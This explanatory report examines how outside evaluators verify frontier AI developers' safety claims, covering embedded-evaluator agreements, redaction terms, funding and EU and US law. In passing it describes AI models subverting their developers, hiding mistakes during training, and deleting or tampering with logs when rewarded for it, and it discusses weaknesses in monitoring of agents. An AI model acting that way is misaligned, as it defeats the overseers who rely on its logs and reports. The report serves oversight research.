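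An auditor can weaken these assumptions, for example by using ordinary customer accounts and questions that look like everyone else's. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed their test to avoid recognisable patterns for this reason, though it requires running a genuine copy of the model locally. Miao and colleagues admit that a reseller might recognise their five questions and send them to the real model. Even imperfect recognition helps a dishonest provider. One that recognises four in five of the auditor's questions is about as hard to catch as one that cheats on a fifth of all requests, which in the earlier example raised the number of answers needed from 385 to 9,800.

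It is even better to choose which answers to check after the provider has given them. If the provider has to prove any answer that somebody later challenges, recognising auditors doesn't help it. The auditor could collect real answers from willing customers and challenge a random selection. Hardware attestation would also work if every customer's connection required it, since the provider couldn't then reserve the genuine model for auditors. An evaluator who can inspect the live servers and their logs doesn't have to rely on questions. All of these methods except the disguised questions need the provider's cooperation, which a regulator or a contract may be able to compel.

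### Models and runs that nobody declared

Suppose a developer published the hash of its new model, proved the model's test scores, served every customer from attested chips and let a verifier replay parts of the training run. It could still have an undisclosed second model that its staff used to write code, and every proof about the first model would remain valid. In nuclear inspectors' terms, these methods can show that a declaration is correct, but not that it is complete. A hash identifies only the model it was computed from. Replaying a training run shows how one set of weights was produced, but not whether the developer trained them further afterward.

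Compute accounting approaches the problem from the other side, by comparing the declared work with the company's use of its chips, as Brundage and colleagues suggest:

unexplained computation = chips × time × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved − declared computation

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them for 30 days at 40 per cent of that speed. The chips perform about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations. If the declared runs add up to 0.8 × 10²⁵, the evaluator can ask about the other 0.24 × 10²⁵.

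The calculation's weak point is the 40 per cent figure. If the evaluator knows only that the true figure lies between 35 and 45, the total could be anywhere from 0.91 to 1.17 × 10²⁵, a range wider than the gap the evaluator was asking about. The calculation would still make it very hard to hide a secret training run that used half the company's chips. But fine-tuning an existing model to behave differently might take less than 1 per cent of the month's computation, which is well within the margin of error. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows about all the chips, including any that the company rents.

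## How do access, payment and publication terms limit the check?

An evaluator needs the developer's agreement to inspect its servers, replay part of a training run or sample its logs. In 2026 evaluators negotiated this access one contract at a time, and the contracts governed both what they could look at and what they could publish.

METR ran its first pilots with developers under non-disclosure agreements and had no right to disclose its findings, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. It also had too little access to judge GPT-4 reliably in its early tests. According to the published account of those tests, a reliable judgement would require the final version of the model and fine-tuning by the evaluators themselves.

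By the autumn of 2026, two developers were offering much more access. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a team from METR this kind of access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reported that OpenAI said the agreements also supported its commitments under the White House Accord.

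### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is the most useful comparison for METR's with Anthropic because Apollo has described its terms in some detail. The Anthropic terms below come from CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The OpenAI terms come from Apollo's summary, which thezvi quotes, and from Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

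| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about whether models subvert OpenAI |
| Conversations with staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the employees |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
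| Possible redactions | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them |

Both developers chose their own evaluators, and in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of the team. Neither company seems to have looked for a lenient evaluator. METR had already criticised Anthropic's risk reports in public, and thezvi, who thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, calls the company's four choices good. The bigger worry is that a developer may not give another contract to an evaluator that embarrasses it.

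METR's terms are also the best Anthropic offers. The company is building three tiers of access, and METR is the only evaluator in the top one. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can also publish without approval, subject to redactions they may publicly dispute. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

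Anthropic has good reason to check a biological weapons review before publication, but the power to remove hazardous details would be enough for that. Because Anthropic can approve or reject the whole review, if none appears, the public can't tell whether SecureBio was slow or Anthropic refused approval. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights afterwards.

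### How much an evaluator may examine

Apollo's work at OpenAI follows a design it had proposed in September, in which the developer makes specific safety claims and the evaluator tries to verify or refute them. The first of the four claims concerns training incentives. The others are that strong tests do not elicit subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

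Specific claims make it harder for either side to be vague about what the evaluator established, but they also leave out a lot. Even if Apollo confirmed all four claims, the company might still store its weights on a badly protected server.

METR's assessment at OpenAI is limited to one training run, the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can sample checkpoints from the run, read records of what the model did, and study what the monitors flagged. OpenAI says METR sets its own priorities within that run, which lets METR follow up on something odd without negotiating a new question. But if another model learned to hide its mistakes during a smaller run, METR would have no reason to come across the problem. As Mother Jones noted, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. When OpenAI made its announcement, it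 had only a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce is looking for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, but has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. Goodfire's job is the least clearly defined. It will study the internals of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and publish what it learns along the way. Much of this work is useful engineering, but it is unlikely to produce a verdict on OpenAI.

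Time limits all of these evaluators. Six people working for four months, at 21 working days a month, have about 500 working days between them. That is far more than the 18 that three investigators had at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, but still only about 125 days for each of Apollo's four claims.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs made a similar complaint about METR's team at Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents. Krell's firm sells security services, so he has some interest in demand for testing, but his point about volume is hard to dispute. Others in the security industry were more positive, and one called the agreement the best news he had seen all week.

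Krell also objected to Anthropic's comparison with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Those banks get bigger teams of examiners and a decades-old process. More importantly, a regulator sends the bank examiners, whereas Anthropic invited METR. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

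### Why model architecture matters

Anthropic's three exclusions include customer data, which METR can probably do without for most questions about risk. Excluding legally privileged material is a little more of a problem, because a company's frankest discussion of an incident may be with its lawyers.

Model architecture, the design of the neural network, is the exclusion most likely to affect METR's conclusions. One question on METR's checklist is how much computation a model does between one piece of visible text and the next. The answer depends on the architecture, so METR may have to take Anthropic's word for it.

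Anthropic's reason for restricting architectural details is that evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak the design. Clubic reports that Anthropic generally tries to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. That is better than a flat ban, but Anthropic decides when the stakes are high enough. Anthropic could answer METR's one question in a written attestation, which would reveal much less than the full design.

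Because of the worry about leaks, the six people also work under binding agreements and apart from the rest of METR. Even colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets but weakens the assessment somewhat, because the six can't show a weak answer to a colleague who might spot it immediately from knowing how another developer handled the same problem.

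### What employees tell Apollo

OpenAI has given Apollo a list of approved employees. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees message one another. This makes omissions harder to notice, because people often learn that a document exists when a colleague mentions it.

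OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. It also said that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as "deep" and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both descriptions could be true, since an evaluator may have deep access to a few things and none to others.

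A second rule bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that for one week of training, a faulty scoring program rewarded a model for deleting its logs. Apollo then has three possible outcomes:

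- OpenAI attests that this happened. Apollo can publish it, but on OpenAI's word, much as if it had come from a questionnaire. The interview has still achieved something, because Apollo might never have thought to put the question.
- Apollo finds the scoring program and the training records, and confirms the story. It can publish this as its own finding, with much better evidence than the conversation.
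- OpenAI declines and Apollo can't find the records. Readers learn that OpenAI wouldn't attest to something, but not what the researcher said.

The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees misremember things and repeat rumours. Financial auditors aren't allowed to rely on conversations alone either. Under the rule, interviews become a source of leads, which can be very valuable to an evaluator who is able to follow them up.

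Whether Apollo can follow it depends largely on OpenAI. Let *a* be the chance that OpenAI attests to a statement, and *r* the chance that Apollo can establish it from records when OpenAI doesn't. Then:

chance that the information is published = a + (1 − a) × r

If OpenAI attested to 90 per cent of the flattering statements employees make and 30 per cent of the unflattering ones, and Apollo could establish half of the rest from records, readers would see 95 per cent of the flattering statements and 65 per cent of the unflattering ones. If Apollo could establish only a tenth of the rest, the figures would be 91 and 37 per cent. Good access to records therefore adds evidence and reduces the bias in which interview statements reach the public. The same agreement lets OpenAI withhold records to protect intellectual property, so on a sensitive subject it could prevent publication by declining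 to attest to a statement and withholding the records Apollo would need to establish it.

### What a refusal to attest reveals

It is usually a mistake to read a company's refusal to confirm an employee's statement as an admission that the statement is false. An honest company must refuse if the statement is false. It may also refuse if the statement is true but confidential, embarrassing, or too difficult for its lawyers to confirm.

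Suppose Apollo initially thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the researcher's story is right. It expects OpenAI to decline every time if the story is false and 60 per cent of the time if it is true. After a refusal, the probability that the story is true is:

(0.70 × 0.60) / (0.70 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 1) ≈ 58%

The refusal has made the story slightly less likely. As long as OpenAI never attests to anything false, a refusal cannot raise the probability above the original 70 per cent, whatever numbers are chosen. The worst case for OpenAI is that the probability stays at 70 per cent, which happens if it refuses to attest to any damaging statement, true or false.

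Apollo would learn more if OpenAI had to give a reason for declining to attest to a statement. OpenAI could attest that the statement is true, attest that it is false, or say that it won't answer because the subject is confidential. A company that attested that a true statement was false would have made a specific false claim, which somebody might later expose. Apollo could also publish how many statements it submitted and how many OpenAI declined, since readers would interpret one refusal in 40 very differently from 15 in 40.

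Asking for an attestation may also expose the employee, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it wants confirmed. If only four people knew about the scoring program and Apollo has met one of them, OpenAI can guess who talked. Apollo could make guessing harder by interviewing all four, or by submitting many statements together, including some that it found in documents. Neither precaution would help an employee who was the only person who knew.

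### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been its technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. The three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluation. After the November announcement, Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back", in a post quoted by Boise State Public Radio.

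The reasons for the dismissals are disputed. Korbak worked with the evaluators, but that doesn't show that OpenAI fired him for it. His criticism of the agreements could be right or wrong whatever the reason for his dismissal. He knows more than most outsiders about how evaluators work at OpenAI, but he also has a grievance against the company.

The effect on other employees depends only partly on who is right. Someone deciding whether to tell Apollo about a problem will know that OpenAI chose the people Apollo can meet, that Apollo may take the statement back to OpenAI for attestation, and that three colleagues in safety recently lost their jobs. This probably makes some employees more cautious. An evaluator can't measure that caution, because an employee who is afraid to mention a problem sounds the same as one who doesn't know of any. For its 2025 review of Anthropic, METR was able to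 contact employees privately, which avoids some of this difficulty.

### Redactions that readers can't see

METR and Redwood Research accepted much tighter publication terms in an earlier pilot at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, and the researchers used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff.

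OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it redacted. They said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent.

If such a summary doesn't mention a particular weakness, a reader can't tell whether the evaluators found none or OpenAI removed the paragraph about it. When evaluators are free to point out redactions, as METR is at Anthropic and Apollo is at OpenAI, the absence of a complaint is mildly reassuring. Developers give up very little by allowing this, because the evaluator can say "we think this redaction was unjustified" without revealing any of the redacted text.

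Even a redaction that the evaluator reports can weaken a finding. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, leaving readers with only Apollo's word that the evidence was good. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) draws on an earlier review in which METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of its report. METR tries to indicate where its conclusions depend on such material.

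The pilot agreement also ended before the evaluators could check OpenAI's fixes. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its live safeguards, but they said they had not verified this. A return visit of a day or two might have been enough to verify it.

Developers have reason to fear both publication and the evaluators themselves. Evaluators who work at several companies could carry secrets from one to another, even by accident, and they are targets for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These risks justify careful handling of the weights or the training methods, but they don't explain why a developer would need to stop an evaluator from saying that something was redacted.

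CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during negotiations. This suggests that evaluators have some bargaining power when a company has publicly promised to give them access.

### AEF-1 and METR's October proposals

OpenAI was right that embedded evaluation has no settled standard, but evaluators had already set out what they wanted in AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluation that covers independence, access and transparency. METR's staff helped write it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR, Transluce and SecureBio have begun to use it. An evaluator that adopts AEF-1 can refuse work on terms that fall short of it, but that doesn't oblige any developer to offer better ones.

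In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter that went further, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It cites AEF-1 as one example of the terms that companies should standardise, and sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent. No developer owns or governs them or has other significant commercial business with them, and their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
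2. Each developer brings in several evaluators with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with one another and with its staff.
3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redaction is limited in time and restricted to a few critical interests, such as security and privacy.
4. The developer can't retaliate against an unflattering report, for example with a lawsuit, and the evaluator's funding would survive one.
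5. Evaluators get the access that senior employees doing comparable work have, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes fairly close to meeting the fifth condition. It falls short because the letter allows exceptions only for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties, and a model's architecture belongs to Anthropic. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is much further from meeting the condition, because an evaluator who has to inform the company before talking to an unapproved employee doesn't have candid and direct communication in the letter's sense.

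OpenAI does better on the second condition because four organisations are starting at once on different problems. Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage. If Apollo and METR reach different conclusions about whether OpenAI's training encourages bad behaviour, readers could learn more from the disagreement than from either report alone, provided both can publish enough detail to show where they differ.

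METR made its own proposals on 14 October, the day before Anthropic's announcement. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. It also outlined one assessment of how well a company controls and monitors its agents, and another of the worst things those agents might plausibly do. For the second, METR wanted evaluators to run their own experiments, ideally with the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. That would include the training code and the simulated environments used to train the agents.

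Experiments would let METR test an explanation. If records show that a model tampered with its logs, for example, METR could put the model in the same situation, change the scoring rule and see whether the tampering stops. OpenAI's agreement lets METR plan experiments to draw out bad behaviour, but only for one run and with access that the two sides have not yet defined publicly. The private interviews that METR asked for are also hard to reconcile with a list of approved employees, at least in the form that Apollo accepted.

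Apollo Research had warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Under its own agreement, both of Apollo's planned reports will list the questions it couldn't assess. Those lists may be the best guide to whether OpenAI's restrictions mattered.

### Who pays the evaluator

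METR doesn't accept payment for assessing the risks of AI systems, according to its *Featured Research*. Developers do give it free model access and computing, including the computing it used to analyse the Hugging Face records. In the six months to August 2026 it raised commitments of around $71 million, so it could presumably keep operating if it lost the goodwill of any one developer.

Suppose, by contrast, that a commercial evaluator earns $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to renew the contract for five more years. If a harsh report would reduce its chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent, the report would cost it an expected $1.5 million (0.3 × $5 million), even if the contract doesn't link the fee to the findings. The letter's ban on payment that depends on results is necessary, but an evaluator can comply with it and still have a strong reason to soften its report.

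Two of the organisations working with developers raise this question more than METR does. Accenture, a consultancy, is evaluating models for Anthropic through its AI business, Faculty. Goodfire will use its commercial platform inside OpenAI, which thezvi thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that could sell itself to the developer it is assessing has a conflict of interest it should disclose.

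Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, but the operational one is harder for any embedded evaluator to meet. METR's team, for example, works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's computers, and couldn't do any of its assessment if Anthropic withdrew that access.

This kind of dependence can affect an evaluator's judgement. METR admitted that it left some unflattering claims out of its *Frontier Risk Report*, partly to keep good relations with the companies. The effect was probably small, because METR considered those claims weak and not very relevant. But a wish to stay on good terms can influence how an evaluator judges a claim's strength and relevance, and readers can't review claims that METR didn't publish. METR was not being paid, so a ban on fees would not have prevented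 these omissions.

The letter's fourth condition is funding that evaluators can count on after an unflattering report. A common fund could provide this. Developers would contribute according to a fixed formula, such as a share of their revenue, and a separate body would choose and pay the evaluators. If one of four equal contributors withdrew, the fund would lose a quarter of its income, while an evaluator that worked only for that developer would lose all of its income. In the Gujarat experiment, pollution auditors were paid from a central pool, though only in combination with other reforms.

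A similar scheme would be harder to run for AI. Gujarat had enough audit firms to assign them at random, but only a handful of organisations can currently assess a leading AI model, and some already have ties to the developers. The body in charge of the fund would also need protection from its largest contributors. And the plants in the experiment had to use the auditor they were assigned, whereas an AI developer that disliked the fund's choice could refuse to let the evaluator in.

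## What does the law require, and what follows a false statement?

A developer can refuse an evaluator access unless a law requires it. By December 2026, the European Union, California, Illinois and New York had passed laws on what developers of the most advanced models must disclose. How much each law helps with verification depends on whether the developer must disclose anything, whether an outsider must check the disclosure, whether that outsider can see the underlying records, and what the penalty is for a false statement.

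| Regime | Must the developer disclose? | Must an outsider check? | May the checker see records? | Maximum penalty for false information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | No, but the European Commission may evaluate a model | Yes, including source code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU code of practice | Signatories promise to | Usually, for the riskiest models | "Appropriate" access | None of its own |
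| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No checker | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No right of access in SB 813 | None in SB 813 for the developer, though the auditor can lose its status |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | No | No checker | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House Accord | No legal duty | Companies have pledged it | Left to the companies | None |

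Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits, which its SB 315 makes annual starting in 2028.

### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. *Article 91* (European Commission online text) lets the Commission ask a developer for the documentation it must keep and for anything else needed to judge whether it complies with the Act. The request must specify the information wanted, the deadline and the fines for a false answer. A company's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible if the reply is wrong or incomplete.

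Under *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's answers aren't enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do this and demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The developer doesn't choose these experts, whereas it does in every private arrangement at Anthropic and OpenAI.

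Under *Article 101*, in the European Commission's text, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for refusing access to the model. The Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a careful company that makes an honest mistake should not be fined. An error like Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would raise the question of negligence if it appeared in a reply to the Commission.

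On the most natural reading of these articles, the fine for false information covers what a developer tells the Commission, not what it tells METR or Apollo Research. But an evaluator who doubts an answer might be able to get the Commission to ask the question again, and the developer would then have to answer under threat of a fine for lying. The Commission may send a formal request at the prompting of the Act's scientific panel of independent experts, if the panel needs the information for its work.

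For some other AI systems, the Act does punish giving false information to a private checker. According to Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XII*, a company that answers a notified body's request with false information faces a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of turnover. Notified bodies are certifiers like TÜV Rheinland in the breast implant case. They examine certain high-risk systems but have no role in checking general-purpose models.

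The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It appears to have no publicly known case yet of fining a developer under Article 101 or forcing one to provide access to a model under Article 92, so nobody knows how readily it will do either.

### What signatories of the EU code promise

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

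That chapter commits signatories to having qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with two exceptions. They can skip the evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early for a suitable evaluator and couldn't find one. The code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Only a handful of organisations can do this work, so the second exception could matter a lot.

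Signatories also promise that, after a model's release, they will give some outside evaluators free access to its most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code imposes no fines, but the Commission considers a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine under the Act. Signatories must include the outside evaluators' reports in the report they send to the AI Office, where confidentiality permits, or explain why there were none. An official can therefore compare the developer's account of an evaluation with the evaluator's own.

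### California's ban on false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. They must also give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts those summaries and the incident reports from the state's public records law, so state officials can read them but an outside evaluator can't obtain them through a records request.

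A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and before releasing a model it must disclose the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. The law does not require anyone outside the company to check these statements.

SB 53 bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, which may be the most useful part of the law for an evaluator. As worded, the ban isn't limited to statements made to the public or the state, so a developer that told METR a serious lie about its monitoring could be breaking the law, though no court has tested this. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

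Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, that is 0.005 per cent of revenue. The EU's maximum penalty for the same company would be about 600 times as large.

### Rules for auditors

California's two newer laws regulate the auditors. AB 1405 will require anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with state law to register from 2029, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors must describe the limits of each audit and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They can't assign someone to an audit if that person was responsible for its subject at the audited company within the past 12 months.

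SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of "independent verification organizations", auditors whose expertise the state has recognised. They may charge the company they assess market rates, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. They can lose their status for a material misrepresentation in an audit report. But the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, sets no penalty for a developer that gives the auditor false information. An auditor that honestly repeated a developer's lie could conceivably face worse consequences under this law than the developer.

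No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and SB 813 gives the organisations no right to see a developer's records. Mondaq's summary of AB 1405 mentions no such right either. An audit might help a developer in court, because SB 813 makes the fact that it took place "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. This gives developers a reason to want an audit, though not necessarily a thorough one.

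The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued later in September, brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027. Mondaq gives two dates for opening the register of auditors, 1 May and 1 December 2027. So in December 2026, no auditors were yet registered under California's law on who may audit AI.

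The order also asked a group of experts for recommendations by 16 November, and the state released their report two days later. Their recommendations would go much further than existing laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the experts recommend mandatory independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, and giving the state the power to order an emergency shutdown.

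CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several proposals that bear more directly on false information. The state would license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, who are sometimes the only people willing to contradict a company. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident, which leaves less time to prepare a self-serving account.

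None of this was law in early December. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention compulsory audits in the statement CalMatters quoted.

### New York and Washington

The final version of New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53. Both require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and New York sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports. The state's attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report or makes false statements. No outsider has to check what the developer reports.

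There is no equivalent federal law. The heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord of September 2026, a "statement of principles" that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord is voluntary. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that nobody has settled who will pay the outside evaluators, what access they will have or whom they will report to. A company that told the public it was keeping these promises while breaking them might still face a claim under other laws for deceiving consumers.

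The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would make testing a federal requirement. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* reports that the bill has some support from both parties, but one supporter was still calling for a committee vote in September.

Any such law would need officials who can judge the results. The federal evaluator, CAISSI (formerly CAISI), has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

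### Three years of audits in New York City

New York City has required audits of some AI systems since July 2023, so there is evidence of how such a law works in practice. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

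The main calculation is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate for one group / selection rate for the most selected group

Suppose a tool selects 80 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women. The rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The auditor normally works from records of how the tool has treated real applicants. These come from the employer or from the tool's vendor, which may combine the records of several customers. If there aren't enough records, the auditor can use test data and explain where they came from. The city doesn't send anyone to collect the data.

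In the example, one department might have received applications from 50 men and 50 women, of whom the tool selected 20 men and 5 women. If the employer left that department out of the file, the remaining figures would be 60 of 150 men and 55 of 150 women, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.92. The published result would be badly misleading even though the auditor's arithmetic was correct.

For their 2024 study *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the new auditing business and found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. An employer must publish an audit to keep using its tool, but the vendor holding the records may have no duty to share them with the auditor.

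In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues studied whether job applicants could find the audit results and notices that the law requires. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13 (3.3 per cent).

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law. Some didn't use such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. It applies only to a tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the employer initially decides whether its tool does so, without having to tell anybody. The researchers called this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt from it.

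Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues did find had impact ratios above 0.8, and they suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern. The tools may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using the tool or decided that the law had never applied to it, which would keep its figures out of the sample.

The city had done little to check compliance. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer department enforced the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases.

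A complaint system works poorly here because a rejected applicant rarely knows that software made the decision, let alone that someone left a department out of a spreadsheet. The fines are also small, at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and there is no separate penalty for giving the auditor false data.

The laws on frontier models avoid the problem of companies exempting themselves. SB 53 covers developers that use more than a set amount of computing power and imposes its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in revenue, so OpenAI fairly obviously can't claim to be exempt. A regulator also has perhaps a dozen companies to watch instead of thousands. But the missing department is a problem in both cases.

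### When a fine changes the answer

Penalties can support verification by discouraging companies from lying. They can also discourage companies from refusing to hand over records. How well they do either depends on the chance that someone detects a lie.

Suppose that answering a question truthfully would delay a release and cost the developer $50 million. The developer's expected cost of lying is:

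chance of detection × fine

If telling the truth would cost a developer $50 million and the fine for lying is $1 million, lying is cheaper even if detection is certain. If the fine is $600 million, telling the truth is cheaper as long as the chance of detection is above 50/600, or about 8 per cent. If nobody could detect the lie, the expected fine is zero, however large the penalty. Volkswagen faced serious penalties all along, but they didn't deter it while regulators tested its cars only on rollers.

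Refusal is easier to detect than a false statement, because a regulator that asks for training records knows whether it received them. A fine for refusal should therefore work well on a company that is honest but secretive.

A fine for refusing to answer may backfire with a dishonest company. Suppose the maximum fine is $600 million for either refusing or lying, the chance of detecting a lie is 5 per cent, and telling the truth would cost the developer $50 million. Refusing would cost $600 million and lying an expected $30 million, so a dishonest developer would lie, and the evaluator would get a false answer that looks like cooperation. Without the fine for refusal, this developer would have declined to answer, and the evaluator would at least have known that something was missing.

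Real companies aren't this calculating, and regulators seldom impose the maximum. A lie about training also usually requires several people to keep quiet, and some will refuse. Fines should also prevent some honest errors, because a legal department that knows about the fines will check an answer before it goes out. But lawyers may also make the answer vaguer, for example by replacing "we did not train on the chain of thought" with "we are not aware of any significant pressure on the chain of thought", which is harder to prove false.

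This makes record-keeping important. If a false statement has a 10 per cent chance of coming to light each year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, but only if the evidence still exists. SB 53 requires developers who publish redacted documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years. Requiring developers to keep dated logs of every safety test and hashes of every checkpoint would probably help verification more than doubling the fine.

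### False claims in court

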